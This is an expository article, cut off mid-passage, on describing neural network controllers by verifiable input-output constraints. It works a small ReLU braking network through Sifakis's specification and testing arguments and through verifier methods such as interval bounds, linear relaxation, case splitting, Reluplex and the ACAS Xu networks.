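# Describing neural networks that control physical systems by verifiable input-output constraints

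## What it means to describe a network by constraints

An input-output constraint is a condition that relates a neural network's output to its input, such as "if the gap to the vehicle ahead is under 20 m, braking is at least 4 m/s²." Computer scientists have long proved such conditions about ordinary programs and circuits, a practice called formal verification. *When to Trust AI* (Kwiatkowska and Zhang, 2023) surveys how researchers have adapted this practice to neural networks, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from code that a person wrote.

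Describing a network by constraints is particularly appealing when the network controls a machine. A network in a car or an aircraft takes in physical quantities, such as distances and speeds, and outputs others, such as a braking rate, so a person can specify numerically how the output should depend on the input. Some researchers consider this a rigorous way to explain what such a network does. They add that the same can't be done for a chatbot, because nobody can state the correct relation between a remark and the reply to it. Whether they are right depends a good deal on what "describing a network by constraints" means, and people use the phrase in several ways.

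### The network as a function

Training adjusts the numbers inside a network, its weights, until the outputs fit a set of examples. After training, the weights are fixed, and the network is a fixed function y = f(x) from lists of numbers to lists of numbers. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026), a set of lecture notes, builds f one layer at a time. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a list of numbers called biases, and applies an activation function. The result is the input to the next layer. Such a network always gives the same y for the same x, but people call it a black box because nobody can look at millions of weights and see what f does.

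A constraint on f usually has two halves. The precondition picks out a set X of inputs, and the postcondition is what must then hold of the output. More generally, the condition can involve input and output at once, which gives the form

for all x in X, P(x, f(x))

where P(x, y) is a predicate, a condition that is true or false of each pair. The extra generality matters for a rule such as "brake in proportion to speed", which nobody can write as a condition on the output alone. Sifakis (2023), in *Testing System Intelligence*, uses the same device to define success at a task: P(x, y) is true when y is a successful output for x.

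The set X can be a small neighbourhood of one input instead of a range of roads and speeds. Kwiatkowska and Zhang call an image classifier locally robust at a given picture if it assigns that picture's correct label to every image within a distance ε of it. According to *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), verification researchers have studied this kind of robustness more than any other property.

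A specification is the full set of constraints that people require a network or system to satisfy. Usage varies; *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026), for example, applies the word to a single pair of input and output conditions.

### A braking controller

A network with two hidden units is small enough to work through by hand. Its inputs are the gap d to the vehicle ahead, in metres, and the car's own speed v, in m/s. Its output is the braking b, in m/s².

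h1 = max(0, v − 0.5d)

h2 = max(0, 0.5v − 0.5d)

b = h1 − h2

This is a ReLU network, in which each unit computes a weighted sum z of its inputs and outputs max(0, z). Each unit is either off, with output 0, or on, with output z. As long as no unit switches, the network computes a single linear formula, so its input space divides into regions, each with its own linear formula.

Suppose the manufacturer's engineers decide that a car travelling at speed close behind another must brake firmly. They write:

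for every d in [0, 20] and every v in [15, 30], b ≥ 4

The speeds range from 54 to 108 km/h. At a gap of 10 m and a speed of 20 m/s, h1 = 20 − 5 = 15 and h2 = 10 − 5 = 5, so b = 10. At 20 m and 15 m/s, h1 = 15 − 10 = 5, while the sum inside h2 is 7.5 − 10 = −2.5, so h2 = 0 and b = 5. Both results satisfy the constraint, but they cover only two of the infinitely many points in the rectangle. Covering the rest requires a proof, which for a network this small means checking a few cases.

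### Prescribed, extracted, complete

The engineers' rule is a prescribed constraint: people wrote it from a requirement, and they could have written it before the network existed. An extracted constraint comes from the other direction. Somebody takes the trained network and derives a condition that it in fact obeys. In the braking network, whenever the gap in metres is no larger than the speed in metres per second, both units are on, and the subtraction gives

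b = (v − 0.5d) − (0.5v − 0.5d) = 0.5v

At 20 m/s, the controller brakes at 10 m/s² whether the vehicle ahead is 19 m away or 1 m away, so the gap does not affect braking over this range. No one specified this behavior, and a reader could not infer it from the rule that b must be at least 4.

One family of methods for extracting constraints, which Kwiatkowska and Zhang call backward analysis, starts from a condition on the output and computes the set of inputs that lead to it. For the condition "no braking at all", it would return the inputs where the gap is at least twice the speed (d ≥ 2v).

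A complete characterisation is more ambitious again. It is a set of constraints that exactly the network's own input-output pairs satisfy, and no others, on a stated domain. For gaps and speeds of zero or more, three lines do it:

- if d ≤ v, then b = 0.5v
- if v < d < 2v, then b = v − 0.5d
- if d ≥ 2v, then b = 0

These lines are enough to determine the network's output for every input, without the network itself. Bollig's lecture notes contain a proof that every ReLU network has such a description. The proof turns the network into a formula of linear real arithmetic, a logic of sums, inequalities and quantifiers over the real numbers. For each unit, the formula sets a variable z equal to the unit's weighted sum and requires that either z ≤ 0 and the unit's output is 0, or z > 0 and the output is z. Combining these conditions across the layers gives a formula that is true of exactly the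 pairs of input x and output f(x).

This result is strong, but it helps human readers only modestly, because the formula is essentially the network in another notation. The three lines above are readable only because the network has two units. A network with k units can have up to 2^k on/off patterns, so a complete characterisation of a large network may be no easier to understand than its weights.

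A prescribed constraint has the opposite weakness, because it can be short, true and proved and still leave almost everything about the network undetermined. A controller satisfies the engineers' rule if it always brakes at 4 m/s², if it always brakes at 40 m/s², or if it brakes harder the further away the other vehicle is, with b = 4 + d. The rule also doesn't restrict braking at a gap of 21 m or a speed of 14 m/s. Proving the rule shows only that f belongs to a very large class of functions, and the engineers chose that class.

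### Proof and testing

Verification here produces either a mathematical proof that a constraint holds for every input in a stated set or a counterexample, which is an input that violates the constraint. Testing checks the constraint only on chosen inputs. Sifakis points out that tests can disprove a property that must hold for all inputs, but cannot prove it when there are infinitely many inputs.

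*A Brief Account of Explainability, Interpretability, and Verifiability in AI* (Bollig, 2025) illustrates the difference with a small network that scores job applicants from two numerical features of a CV. The constraint is that, when both features are zero or more, the score must be at least as large as each feature. The network satisfies this for the features (3, 2), with a score of 3.049, and for (4, 9), with a score of 9.026. For (4, 93) the score is 92.79, which is less than 93, and this one case is enough to show that the network does not satisfy the constraint. It follows from the weights that, when the first feature is 4, the network satisfies the constraint for values of the second up to about 18 and violates it for all larger values, so tests that used only small numbers could miss the violation.

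A verifier is a program that attempts such proofs, usually by looking for a counterexample. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* poses this task as a search for an input that satisfies the precondition but whose output satisfies an *unsafe* condition. If the verifier can show that no such input exists, the original constraint holds.

A verifier is sound if it never reports a false constraint as proved, and complete if it always reaches an answer given enough time. (This use of "complete" is unrelated to a complete characterisation, which is a property of a description.) Kwiatkowska and Zhang explain that many practical tools are sound but incomplete. These tools replace the network with an approximation that encloses all its possible outputs. This lets them handle larger networks, but they return "unknown" when the enclosure is too loose to show whether the constraint holds. Researchers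 study ReLU networks most because these are piecewise linear, so if the constraints are too, a verifier can in principle determine exactly whether the network satisfies them. Even then, researchers often approximate to save time.

Everything so far concerns the function f by itself, which control engineers call open-loop analysis. But a braking command slows the car, which changes the gap and speed that the network receives as its next inputs. Closed-loop analysis includes this feedback by studying the network together with the physical system it controls. Bollig notes that requirements on controllers in this setting tend to mix arithmetic with time, as in "whenever the variable reaches a critical threshold, it soon falls back below it". An open-loop constraint such as "b is at least 4" does not guarantee a closed-loop requirement such as "the car never hits the one in front", because the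 example controller can satisfy its constraint and the car can still collide.

### What people want from an explanation

In Bollig's 2025 slides, a system is "explainable" if people can comprehend its decisions, and "verifiable" if somebody can formally prove that it meets a specification. A proved constraint is clear and certain, but whether it also explains the system depends on what the person asking for an explanation wants to do with it.

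Another driver mostly wants to predict what the car will do if, say, the gap closes to 12 m. A complete characterisation answers this exactly, while the rule b ≥ 4 gives only a lower bound. A safety authority wants assurance that nothing goes wrong in a stated range of conditions, and a proved prescribed constraint can give that assurance, even if it conveys little else. An engineer looking for faults would learn more from the extracted fact that braking does not depend on the gap whenever d ≤ v, or from a counterexample if the verifier finds one. A prescribed constraint also at least has an author, which matters for accountability, described in the slides as clear and traceable responsibility for outcomes. After a crash, a court may care less about the weights than about what the manufacturer promised.

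Much of the practical work on explaining networks instead scores the features of a single input by how much each mattered to the output. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), one of the best-known methods, perturbs the input slightly many times, records the outputs, and fits a simple linear model to them. Around the point d = 10, v = 20, with perturbations small enough that no unit switches, the fit on the braking network gives speed a weight of 0.5 and the gap a weight of 0. Around d = 20, v = 15, it gives speed a weight of 1 and the gap a weight of −0.5. Someone who saw only the first result could easily conclude that distance does not affect the controller's output.

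SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) uses a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. In its simplest form, it changes the features one at a time from a reference input to the actual one, in every possible order, and averages the change in output that each feature brings. For example, the reference could be d = 20, v = 15, where b = 5, and the input to explain could be d = 10, v = 20, where b = 10. Changing the gap first raises b to 7.5, and changing the speed then raises it to 10. Changing the speed first raises b to 10, and changing the gap then adds nothing. The averages are 1.25 for the gap and 3.75 for the speed. For the same input, LIME gives the gap no weight, while SHAP attributes a quarter of the increase in b to it. Both results are correct, because LIME measures local slope and SHAP measures change from a reference.

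A proved constraint holds for every input it covers, whereas the scores from both methods describe one input, or a cloud of sampled inputs around it, and support no conclusion about other inputs. Kwiatkowska and Zhang add that heuristic explanations of this kind lack robustness, because a small perturbation of the input can change them. Even Anchors, a successor to LIME whose if-then rules resemble constraints, rates those rules by the fraction of sampled inputs that agree with them. However, these methods need no specification, so they apply to tasks for which nobody knows how to write P. They also try to explain why the network produced one output and not another, which a constraint such as b ≥ 4 does not.

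### Where the disagreements lie

The division between physical control and conversation draws heavily on Sifakis (2026). *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* separates "technical" systems, such as an autopilot, for which a predicate on inputs and outputs defines the correct output, from "non-technical" systems, such as a language model, whose sensory or linguistic inputs and outputs somebody has to interpret. Sifakis thinks the properties of neural networks can only be tested, not proved, even when the criterion of success is perfectly formal. The verification researchers disagree because of theorems like Bollig's, but a theorem about what is possible in principle doesn't settle whether proof is practical for networks of useful size.

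Some go beyond verification and hold that an explanation should also come with a proof, since feature scores can mislead. Kwiatkowska and Zhang describe methods that look for a set of features that guarantees a decision however the remaining features vary. Others hold that a person can have any number of proved constraints and still not understand why the network behaves as it does. People who accept the proofs also disagree on practical questions, such as whether engineers can write the right constraints and how useful a guarantee about f is once the car is moving. The boundary Sifakis draws at language may be less firm than he makes it, since he allows that some answers, such as the name of a capital city, can be checked without ambiguity.

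## The case that physical tasks can be specified and conversation cannot

Joseph Sifakis, who draws this boundary and has doubts about proving properties of neural networks, is a computer scientist at the Verimag laboratory in Grenoble. He won the 2007 Turing Award for his work on model checking, a method that proves properties of a system by exploring every state that a model of it can reach.

Sifakis's argument about language started as a criticism of the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. In *Testing System Intelligence*, he objects that the judge decides by subjective criteria and that the choice of questions can favour one side. People also move about and deal with one another, which a written conversation can't test.

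### The replacement test

Sifakis proposes asking instead whether one system could take over another's job. He writes the behaviour of a system S as

y = C[S](x)

where C is the test context, which determines the inputs x and outputs y that an experimenter can observe. For a self-driving car, C is its operational design domain, the stated roads, speeds, weather and traffic rules under which it is meant to work. With P(x, y) as the criterion of success, a system S1 can replace a system S2 if

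for all t in Dom(x), P(t, C[S2](t)) ⇒ P(t, C[S1](t))

where Dom(x) is the set of possible inputs. In words, S1 succeeds on every input on which S2 succeeds. If they succeed on exactly the same inputs, they are equivalent as far as P is concerned.

The engineers' braking rule, b ≥ 4, shows how much the replacement test depends on P. The small network and the perverse controller b = 4 + d both satisfy the rule over the range it covers, so they are equivalent under the test and either can replace the other. The test is also easier to pass wherever S2, the system being replaced, does badly. A machine that fails to brake at a gap of 18 m can still replace a tired driver who also fails there, and any system can replace one that never succeeds.

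Sifakis adds that P should account for time, because a purely functional comparison can't distinguish a fast system from one that responds too late to be useful.

The Turing test is a special case of this formula. S1 and S2 are a person and a machine, x ranges over questions, y ranges over answers, and P stands for whatever criteria the judge applies. The formula therefore fits conversation as well as driving, but they differ in whether anyone can write P down.

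### Quantities and answers

For driving, Sifakis sketches what P would look like. The input for each vehicle is a scenario consisting of its initial position, its speed and its destination. The output is the sequence of positions it then passes through, with its motion at each one. P includes safety, such as the absence of collisions, and performance, such as the absence of congestion. These are conditions on numbers, so a program can read the distance between two cars from a recorded run and check whether it ever reached zero, without anyone interpreting what the cars did.

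The x and y in this example belong to the whole vehicle in traffic, so P is a closed-loop requirement. The network inside the car has different inputs and outputs, which may be camera images and steering commands. Nobody can write a formula for which arrays of pixels show a pedestrian, but a controller that receives the gap and the speed as numbers avoids this problem. In his 2026 paper, Sifakis counts sensory inputs, along with linguistic ones, as a mark of non-technical systems, yet his main example of a technical system is the autonomous vehicle. These two statements are compatible if a vehicle counts as technical when engineers describe it by positions and speeds, but the perception network inside it does not.

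He excludes conversation because nobody has characterised the relation between prompts and responses precisely enough to specify P without ambiguity. In 2023 he made an exception for restricted parts of a language that have a rigorous semantics. His 2026 example is the question "What is the capital of France?" No formal rule leads from the question to "Paris", and the connection rests on statistical correlation and human judgement. People can still check that answer, but he thinks evaluating whether a response is fair or free of bias has no objective value.

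Two things can therefore be missing: a formula for P and agreement about the verdict. An answer about a capital city lacks only the formula, but a judgement of fairness often lacks both. The lack of a formula extends well beyond conversation, to anything that works from images, while the lack of agreement affects only part of conversation.

A formula isn't always enough to judge a system's output. Sifakis classes both autopilots and chess-playing systems as technical. The rules of chess determine which moves are legal and, because the game is finite, they also determine in principle whether a move preserves a win. For most positions, though, nobody can compute the answer. Driving is easier to judge because a collision is obvious once it has happened. That supports Sifakis's case at least as much as the fact that a driving system's inputs are numbers.

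### Six cases compared

Sifakis compares six systems by the property at issue, who or what judges success, and how strong the evidence from tests can be. The question marks are his.

| System | Property | Judge of success | Evidence from tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar system | Newton's theory | Measurements | Conclusive |
| Flight controller | Safety properties | Automated analysis of runs | Conclusive |
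| Population | Response to a treatment, such as a vaccine | Experts analysing clinical data | Statistical |
| Image classifier | Correct labelling of images as cat or dog | A person with unambiguous criteria | Statistical? |
| Simulated self-driving system | Formal properties, such as traffic rules | Automated analysis of runs | Statistical? |
| ChatGPT | Relation between questions and answers in natural language | A person with subjective criteria | None that is objective |

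The solar system and the flight controller both have mathematical models. Engineers can use a model to reason about what happens between the inputs they test, which is why Sifakis treats a failure to refute the property as conclusive. That overstates the evidence for Newton's theory, since astronomers had found by 1859 that Mercury's orbit departs from its predictions. For the flight controller, the strength of the evidence depends on how accurate the model is.

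Nobody has a detailed model of how each member of a population responds to a vaccine, but statisticians know how to draw a sample that represents the relevant groups in proportion, and the experts follow a method fixed in advance. A second trial should therefore give a similar result.

The question marks stand for a missing theory of sampling. For the image classifier, P has no formula, but people agree on what a cat looks like, so a human judge is good enough. The hard part is choosing pictures that represent all the others. For the self-driving system, a program can check formally whether a run broke a traffic rule, and the hard part is again choosing scenarios. Sifakis argues that the simulated miles companies often cite, even 10 billion of them, prove little unless somebody relates them to real miles, with their various roads, traffic and weather. He repeated this in an October 2026 Chinese-language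 interview, *图灵奖得主希发基思：警惕AI“要挟式”示强，AI闯祸必须对开发者追责* (吴, 2026), and added that the industry lacks an adequate method for judging scientifically whether a self-driving system is safe.

The classifier and the self-driving system have the same grade of evidence, although only the self-driving system has a formal P. The flight controller and the self-driving system both have a formal P and an automated judge, but their grades differ because engineers have a model of the flight controller and none of the neural network. By Sifakis's own comparison, the strength of the evidence depends on having a model, or at least a good way to sample, rather than on being able to state P. Stating P is still useful because it removes the need for human judgement about each run.

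ChatGPT comes last because it lacks a clear P, an objective judge and a sampling method. In 2023 Sifakis asked whether examinations could replace rigorous testing for such systems, as they do for people. He saw two obstacles. Slight changes to a question can change a network's answer, and people are better at avoiding contradictions because they check what they say against common sense. By 2026 he was firmer, holding that passing a medical examination would not qualify an AI system to practise medicine, because examiners assume that a human candidate has judgement and is accountable. He repeated the point in a speech in Shanghai that October, according to IT之家's *图灵奖得主约瑟夫 · 斯发基斯呼吁建立全球 AI 监管标准，这是人类共同的责任* (2026). He makes the same objection to giving a driving system the human driving test, so it applies to the technical system as much as to the language model.

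### What a rigorous test requires

In Sifakis's account, a test needs a generator that picks inputs and an oracle that decides from each resulting run whether P is true. The oracle can be a program, or a human expert who judges by unambiguous criteria and can justify them. Picking the inputs is the hard part. Random choice is impractical for safety-critical systems, where the target may be fewer than 10⁻⁸ failures per hour. A single vehicle would have to drive nonstop for more than 11,000 years to accumulate 10⁸ hours.

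Testers therefore group inputs. If P gives the same verdict on two test cases, they are equivalent for P, and one test per group is enough. Sifakis then introduces two functions. The efficiency function, eff(T), assigns to a set of test cases T a number between 0 and 1 that measures how far T explores the behaviour relevant to P. The score function, sc(T, R), takes the test cases and the set R of resulting runs and measures how likely it is that the system satisfies P. For ordinary software, eff might be the percentage of lines of code that the tests exercise, and sc the average success rate. He requires the following:

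- Monotonicity: if T1 is a subset of T2, then eff(T1) ≤ eff(T2).
- Consistency: if t1 and t2 are equivalent for P, then eff({t1}) = eff({t2}).
- Reproducibility: if eff(T1) = eff(T2), then sc(T1, R1) and sc(T2, R2) are similar, to a degree that the theory estimates.

Monotonicity means that adding tests never makes a test set less efficient. Reproducibility is what makes testing objective in Sifakis's sense, since without it the result depends on which inputs the testers happened to choose.

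Suppose two teams test a braking controller against the engineers' rule. They divide the range of gaps and speeds into 12 cells, each 5 m by 5 m/s, and define efficiency (eff) as the fraction of cells that contain at least one test. Each team tests one point in every cell, for an efficiency of 1. The small network passes all their tests because it satisfies the constraint everywhere. But suppose a larger network fails to brake at gaps between 11.9 m and 12.1 m. A team that tests a 12 m gap finds the fault, while a team that tests 13 m instead reports that the controller passed every test, even though both test sets have an efficiency of 1.

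Neural networks are prone to this kind of fault. An adversarial example is a corrupted version of an input that the network gets wrong although the oracle can't distinguish it from the original. A person sees the same cat in both pictures, so the two should count as equivalent and have the same efficiency. But the network labels only one correctly, so the scores differ and reproducibility fails. This argument works if "equivalent" means that the same outputs would be correct for both inputs, which is presumably what Sifakis intends. His formal definition, however, depends on whether P is true of the runs that the system actually produces, and by that definition an adversarial pair isn't equivalent. He thinks testers could relax the reproducibility requirement if researchers found statistical criteria for what causes adversarial examples and what amplifies them.

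By 2026 Sifakis had another reason for doubt, this one directly about driving. Engineers often test the most difficult cases, assuming that a system that handles those will handle easier ones. He cites simulations of four open autopilots, which he ran with Li, Yan and Zhang, as evidence that this assumption is false. An autopilot that gets through a difficult scenario may fail when the experimenters remove some of the surrounding vehicles. He concludes that these systems are not rational, since a rational driver who can handle the harder situation can handle the easier one.

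This takes away one of testers' main ways of choosing inputs, but it doesn't count against specification. "If the vehicle succeeds in a scenario, it also succeeds in the same scenario with one car fewer" is itself a precise condition, and the simulations showed that it is false.

In the interview by 吴, Sifakis says that verifying a single driving manoeuvre does not show that a sequence of manoeuvres is safe. The specification for each manoeuvre therefore needs to cover the transition to the next.

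### A finite conversation and an infinite road

Sifakis notes that conversation is simpler than physical control in one respect, the size of its domain. Text consists of discrete symbols, and every question and answer has a finite length, so P for a conversation test is a finite relation that a machine could in principle store as a list matching questions to answers. He compares this to the Chinese room, John Searle's thought experiment in which a person who knows no Chinese produces suitable Chinese replies by following a rule book. A machine with the complete list would pass the Turing test, and Sifakis takes this to defeat the test's purpose. Physical quantities vary continuously, so a controller has infinitely many possible test cases even when each experiment is short, and no list can contain them all.

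People can state a criterion for physical control, which has an infinite domain, but have stated none for conversation, which has a finite domain.

This contrast is less sharp in practice. A vocabulary of 50,000 words gives about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible 100-word questions, too many to ever list. A digital controller doesn't receive truly continuous quantities. If the gap and the speed arrive as 32-bit numbers, there are about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible pairs, and testing them all at a billion per second would take nearly 600 years. That is far too long, but it is much less work than trying every question. But a whole drive is a long sequence of such readings, and the number of possible sequences is again enormous.

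An infinite domain is also less of an obstacle to proof than to testing. The inequality b ≥ 4 covers infinitely many gaps and speeds because numbers have an order and an arithmetic that a proof can use. Meanings have no comparable structure, so we generally can't infer the correct reply to one question from the correct reply to another that differs by a word.

A finite list of approved question-and-answer pairs would be a formal predicate, and anyone could write a short one, but others would have no reason to accept it as the definition of a good reply. In Sifakis's view, then, conversation lacks a predicate P that people would agree is the right one. Engineers who write P for a braking controller need that agreement too, though they are more likely to get it.

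### How far Sifakis goes

Sifakis holds that people can formally state what a system controlling a machine must do, but that no one can currently prove that a neural network does it. His argument therefore supports only half of the claim that input-output constraints can rigorously explain a network that controls a machine. In 2023, he wrote that practical explainability based on rigorous behavioural models "seems currently out of reach", and concluded that researchers could validate networks only empirically.

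He accepts that such models are possible in theory, since engineers know a network's structure and the function each unit computes. But he thinks the nonlinear activation functions and complex structure prevent people from turning this knowledge into a usable model of the network's overall behaviour. One of the two works he cites for the theoretical possibility is a 2017 paper by Guy Katz and colleagues on Reluplex, a verifier for neural networks. Proofs from such tools count against his broader statement that nobody can yet validate networks by reasoning.

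For Sifakis, explainability means having a nearly complete model of what the network does, and verification comes after it. Sifakis keeps this order in 2026, giving the lack of explainability as the reason why networks can only be tested. Someone who regards a proved constraint as an explanation reverses the order. On that view, a verifier can prove that b is at least 4 before anybody has a readable model of the network, and the proof teaches people something about it. Sifakis's argument about P is compatible with either order.

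His view of the boundary has hardly changed since 2023. He has developed a remark about controllers and conversations into an explicit distinction between technical and non-technical systems, and he now says that only a minority of AI systems are technical. He has become more pessimistic about assurance. In 2023 he presented its limits as limits of current knowledge, but in 2026 he predicts that even technical AI systems will not reach the level of assurance that engineers achieve for traditional critical systems. He suggests that agents with an explicit store of knowledge might partly make up for this, but he calls that a potential avenue, not a proven solution.

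The larger change concerns what anyone can learn from inputs and outputs. In 2023 he put "human-centric" properties outside the scope of rigorous testing, because nobody can define them in terms of what an experimenter observes. In 2026 he calls properties of this kind cognitive and makes trustworthiness depend on them. If a car runs a red light, its observed behaviour doesn't reveal whether it lacked the traffic rule or had the rule and preferred the risk. He expresses irresponsible action by the formula

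does(x, a) ∧ knows(x, ¬right(x, do(x, a), N))

which means that agent x performs action a while knowing that the norms N stored in its knowledge base do not permit it. An observer can check the first part from outside, but the second requires access to what the agent knows. *A Reference Architecture for Autonomous Networks* (2025) draws a similar line between behavioural and cognitive properties, and describes the validation of the cognitive ones as still poorly understood.

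If Sifakis is right about this, even a complete characterisation of a driving network would leave out part of what people need to trust it. An engineer who cares only that the car never hits anything may not need that part, since the absence of collisions is a behavioural property that P can fully express.

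## The case that constraints can be proved of trained networks

People who build verifiers argue that a trained network is a fixed computation. As Bollig points out, it follows a precise sequence of instructions, as a program does, so the same methods of proof apply to it in principle. This is their reply to Sifakis, who wrote in 2023 that researchers could validate neural networks only by experiment.

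A verifier could always determine whether a ReLU network satisfies linear constraints by checking each of the network's finitely many linear regions. How much computation a proof needs remains open, and verification methods differ mainly in how much of this checking they avoid.

The braking network is small enough to show each method at work. Its formulas are

h1 = max(0, v − 0.5d)

h2 = max(0, 0.5v − 0.5d)

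b = h1 − h2

and the engineers want b ≥ 4 for every gap d in [0, 20] and every speed v in [15, 30]. Verification researchers call such a set of ranges a box.

### Interval bounds

The simplest method feeds ranges through the network instead of single numbers. The weighted sum inside h1 is smallest at the lowest speed and the largest gap, where it is 15 − 10 = 5, and largest at the highest speed and no gap, where it is 30. So h1 is always on and lies in [5, 30]. The sum inside h2 runs from 7.5 − 10 = −2.5 to 15, so h2 lies in [0, 15]. Subtracting the largest h2 from the smallest h1 gives

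b ≥ 5 − 15 = −10

This is true but useless, since the engineers need at least 4. The method treats h1 and h2 as independent, although both depend on the same gap and speed. h1 equals 5 only at a gap of 20 m and a speed of 15 m/s, and h2 equals 15 only at 0 m and 30 m/s, so the two values can't occur together.

Interval bounds are still useful because they take little computation and show which units can switch. Kwiatkowska and Zhang call a unit "unstable" if its weighted sum can be either negative or positive. On this box h1 never switches, so only h2 is unstable. The proof has to deal with the bend in the ReLU only at unstable units.

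### Linear relaxation

A better method bounds each unstable unit by linear functions of its weighted sum z, which keeps track of how the units depend on the inputs. If z ranges from l, which is negative, to u, which is positive, then Kwiatkowska and Zhang's bounds amount to

αz ≤ max(0, z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

where α can be any number from 0 to 1. The upper bound is the straight line that joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph, at z = l and z = u. The graph lies on or below that line because it bends upwards.

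For h2, l = −2.5 and u = 15, so

h2 ≤ 15(z + 2.5)/17.5 = (6/7)z + 15/7

with z = 0.5v − 0.5d. The other unit needs no approximation, because it is always on and equals v − 0.5d. Since b falls as h2 rises, the upper bound on h2 gives a lower bound on b:

b ≥ (v − 0.5d) − (6/7)(0.5v − 0.5d) − 15/7 = (4/7)v − (1/14)d − 15/7

The right-hand side rises with speed and falls with the gap, so its minimum over the box is at v = 15 and d = 20, where it equals 60/7 − 10/7 − 15/7 = 5. This proves that b ≥ 5, and therefore b ≥ 4, at each of the infinitely many points in the box.

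The bound is exact here because the network brakes at 5 m/s² at that corner. Bounds for larger networks are seldom exact, because each unstable unit adds some slack, which grows from layer to layer. The final bound may be too loose to prove the constraint.

The choice of α also affects the upper limit on braking. Subtracting the lower bound αz from h1 gives b ≤ v − 0.5d − αz. With α = 0, this allows braking of up to 30 m/s² on the box, but with α = 1 it reduces to b ≤ 0.5v, which is exact and at most 15 m/s². The verifier α,β-CROWN tunes the slopes of its bounds by gradient ascent, a close relative of the method used to train networks. It won the annual contest described by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025).

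### Case splitting

If the bounds are too loose to prove the constraint, the verifier can use branch and bound, which divides the problem into parts and bounds each one separately. The verifier discards every part whose bound proves the constraint and divides the others again.

One option is to divide the braking box. Halving both sides twice gives 16 smaller boxes, each 5 m by 3.75 m/s. The interval method gave a lower bound of only −10 for the whole box, but it gives at least 5 on 12 of the smaller ones. On the four with the lowest speeds it gives 3.125, which is slightly too low. Dividing each of those four into quarters raises every bound to at least 5, so even the crudest method proves the constraint with 28 boxes in all.

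Dividing the input ranges works well when a network has few inputs. Halving every range gives 4 boxes for a network with two inputs and 32 for one with five, but 2³⁰⁷² for one that takes a 32-by-32-pixel colour image. For networks with many inputs, dividing by whether a unit is on or off works better. Kaulen and colleagues describe a French verifier, PyRAT, that can divide by input range on small problems and by unit state on larger ReLU networks.

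In the braking network, only h2 needs splitting:

- if v ≥ d, h2 is on and b = 0.5v
- if v < d, h2 is off and b = v − 0.5d

The first line gives at least 7.5 m/s² and the second at least 15 − 10 = 5. Neither case involves any approximation, because no unit can still switch. Together the two lines are also a complete characterisation of the network on this box. (The full description had a third line, for d ≥ 2v, but here the gap is at most 20 m and 2v is at least 30.)

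The relaxation proved the engineers' rule without separating these two cases. A verifier that splits only where its bounds are too loose can also leave most of a network's regions unexamined. It can therefore be possible to prove a prescribed constraint on a network even when a complete characterisation of the network would be far too long to write down.

### Encoding as a satisfiability problem

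A verifier can also write the whole question as a formula and ask a general-purpose solver for a solution. The formula describes the network, the box and the opposite of what the engineers want:

- 0 ≤ d ≤ 20 and 15 ≤ v ≤ 30
- z1 = v − 0.5d, and either (z1 ≤ 0 and h1 = 0) or (z1 > 0 and h1 = z1)
- z2 = 0.5v − 0.5d, and either (z2 ≤ 0 and h2 = 0) or (z2 > 0 and h2 = z2)
- b = h1 − h2 and b < 4

Any solution would be a counterexample. The two units can be on or off in four combinations. The two with h1 off are impossible, since z1 is at least 5. With both units on, b < 4 means 0.5v < 4, so the speed must be under 8 m/s. With only h1 on, b < 4 means v − 0.5d < 4, which at 15 m/s or more requires a gap above 22 m. Both cases fall outside the box, so there is no counterexample.

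With n units, the solver may face 2ⁿ combinations. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, found that general solvers ran into this growth in practice. They gave five such solvers eight simple questions about two networks with 300 units each, and allowed four hours per question. Two solvers answered none, two answered two each, and the best answered three. Reluplex, the solver they wrote for ReLU networks, answered all eight, taking between 2 and 93 seconds on each.

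Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for systems of linear inequalities. Simplex starts from values that may break some of the inequalities, and repairs them one at a time. Katz and colleagues let the ReLUs be broken for a while in the same way. In their example, the output is the sum of two units, max(0, x) and max(0, −x), and the question is whether any x between 0 and 1 gives an output between 0.5 and 1. The solver starts with every value at 0:

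1. The output is too small, so the solver raises it to 0.5, which requires the first unit to output 0.5.
2. That unit's weighted sum is still 0, which breaks the ReLU, so the solver raises the sum to 0.5.
3. The sum equals the input, so x becomes 0.5.
4. The second unit's sum is now −0.5 and its output is 0, as it should be.

Everything is consistent, so x = 0.5 is a solution. The solver found it without splitting on any unit, that is, without treating the unit's on and off states as separate cases. In the experiments, it split on a unit only after working on that unit's ReLU five times. It also kept tightening its bounds, and after it had split on about 10% of the units, the bounds often determined the state of all the others.

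### The ACAS Xu networks

Katz and colleagues developed Reluplex to check a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Its designers had stored precomputed advice in a table of more than 2 GB, a concern because certified aircraft hardware has limited memory. Neural networks trained to reproduce the table needed less than 3 MB. Engineers had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but Katz and colleagues wanted proofs that also covered the situations between those tested.

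There are 45 networks, one for each combination of five possible previous advisories and nine values of the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation. Each network has 300 ReLU units in six hidden layers and takes five inputs:

- ρ, the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), in feet
- θ, the direction of the intruder, as an angle from the aircraft's own heading, in radians
- ψ, the intruder's heading relative to the aircraft's own, in radians
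- v_own and v_int, the two speeds, in feet per second

Each of the five outputs is the score for one piece of advice: "clear of conflict" (no turn is needed), weak left, strong left, weak right or strong right. The system gives the advice with the lowest score.

Katz and colleagues checked ten constraints, which they numbered φ1 to φ10. φ3 concerns an intruder directly ahead that is flying towards the aircraft:

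for every ρ in [1500, 1800], θ in [−0.06, 0.06], ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980 and v_int ≥ 960, the score for "clear of conflict" is not the lowest

They proved this for all 42 networks they checked. At these speeds, the aircraft close the distance in under a second. The proof therefore rules out absurd advice, but it doesn't show which turn the network recommends or whether any turn would come in time.

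φ8 concerns an intruder behind and to the right, flying in nearly the same direction. It applies to a single network, for a previous advisory of "weak left" and 100 seconds until the aircraft lose vertical separation:

for every ρ in [0, 60760], θ in [−π, −0.75π], ψ in [−0.1, 0.1], and v_own and v_int in [600, 1200], the lowest score is that of "weak left" or "clear of conflict"

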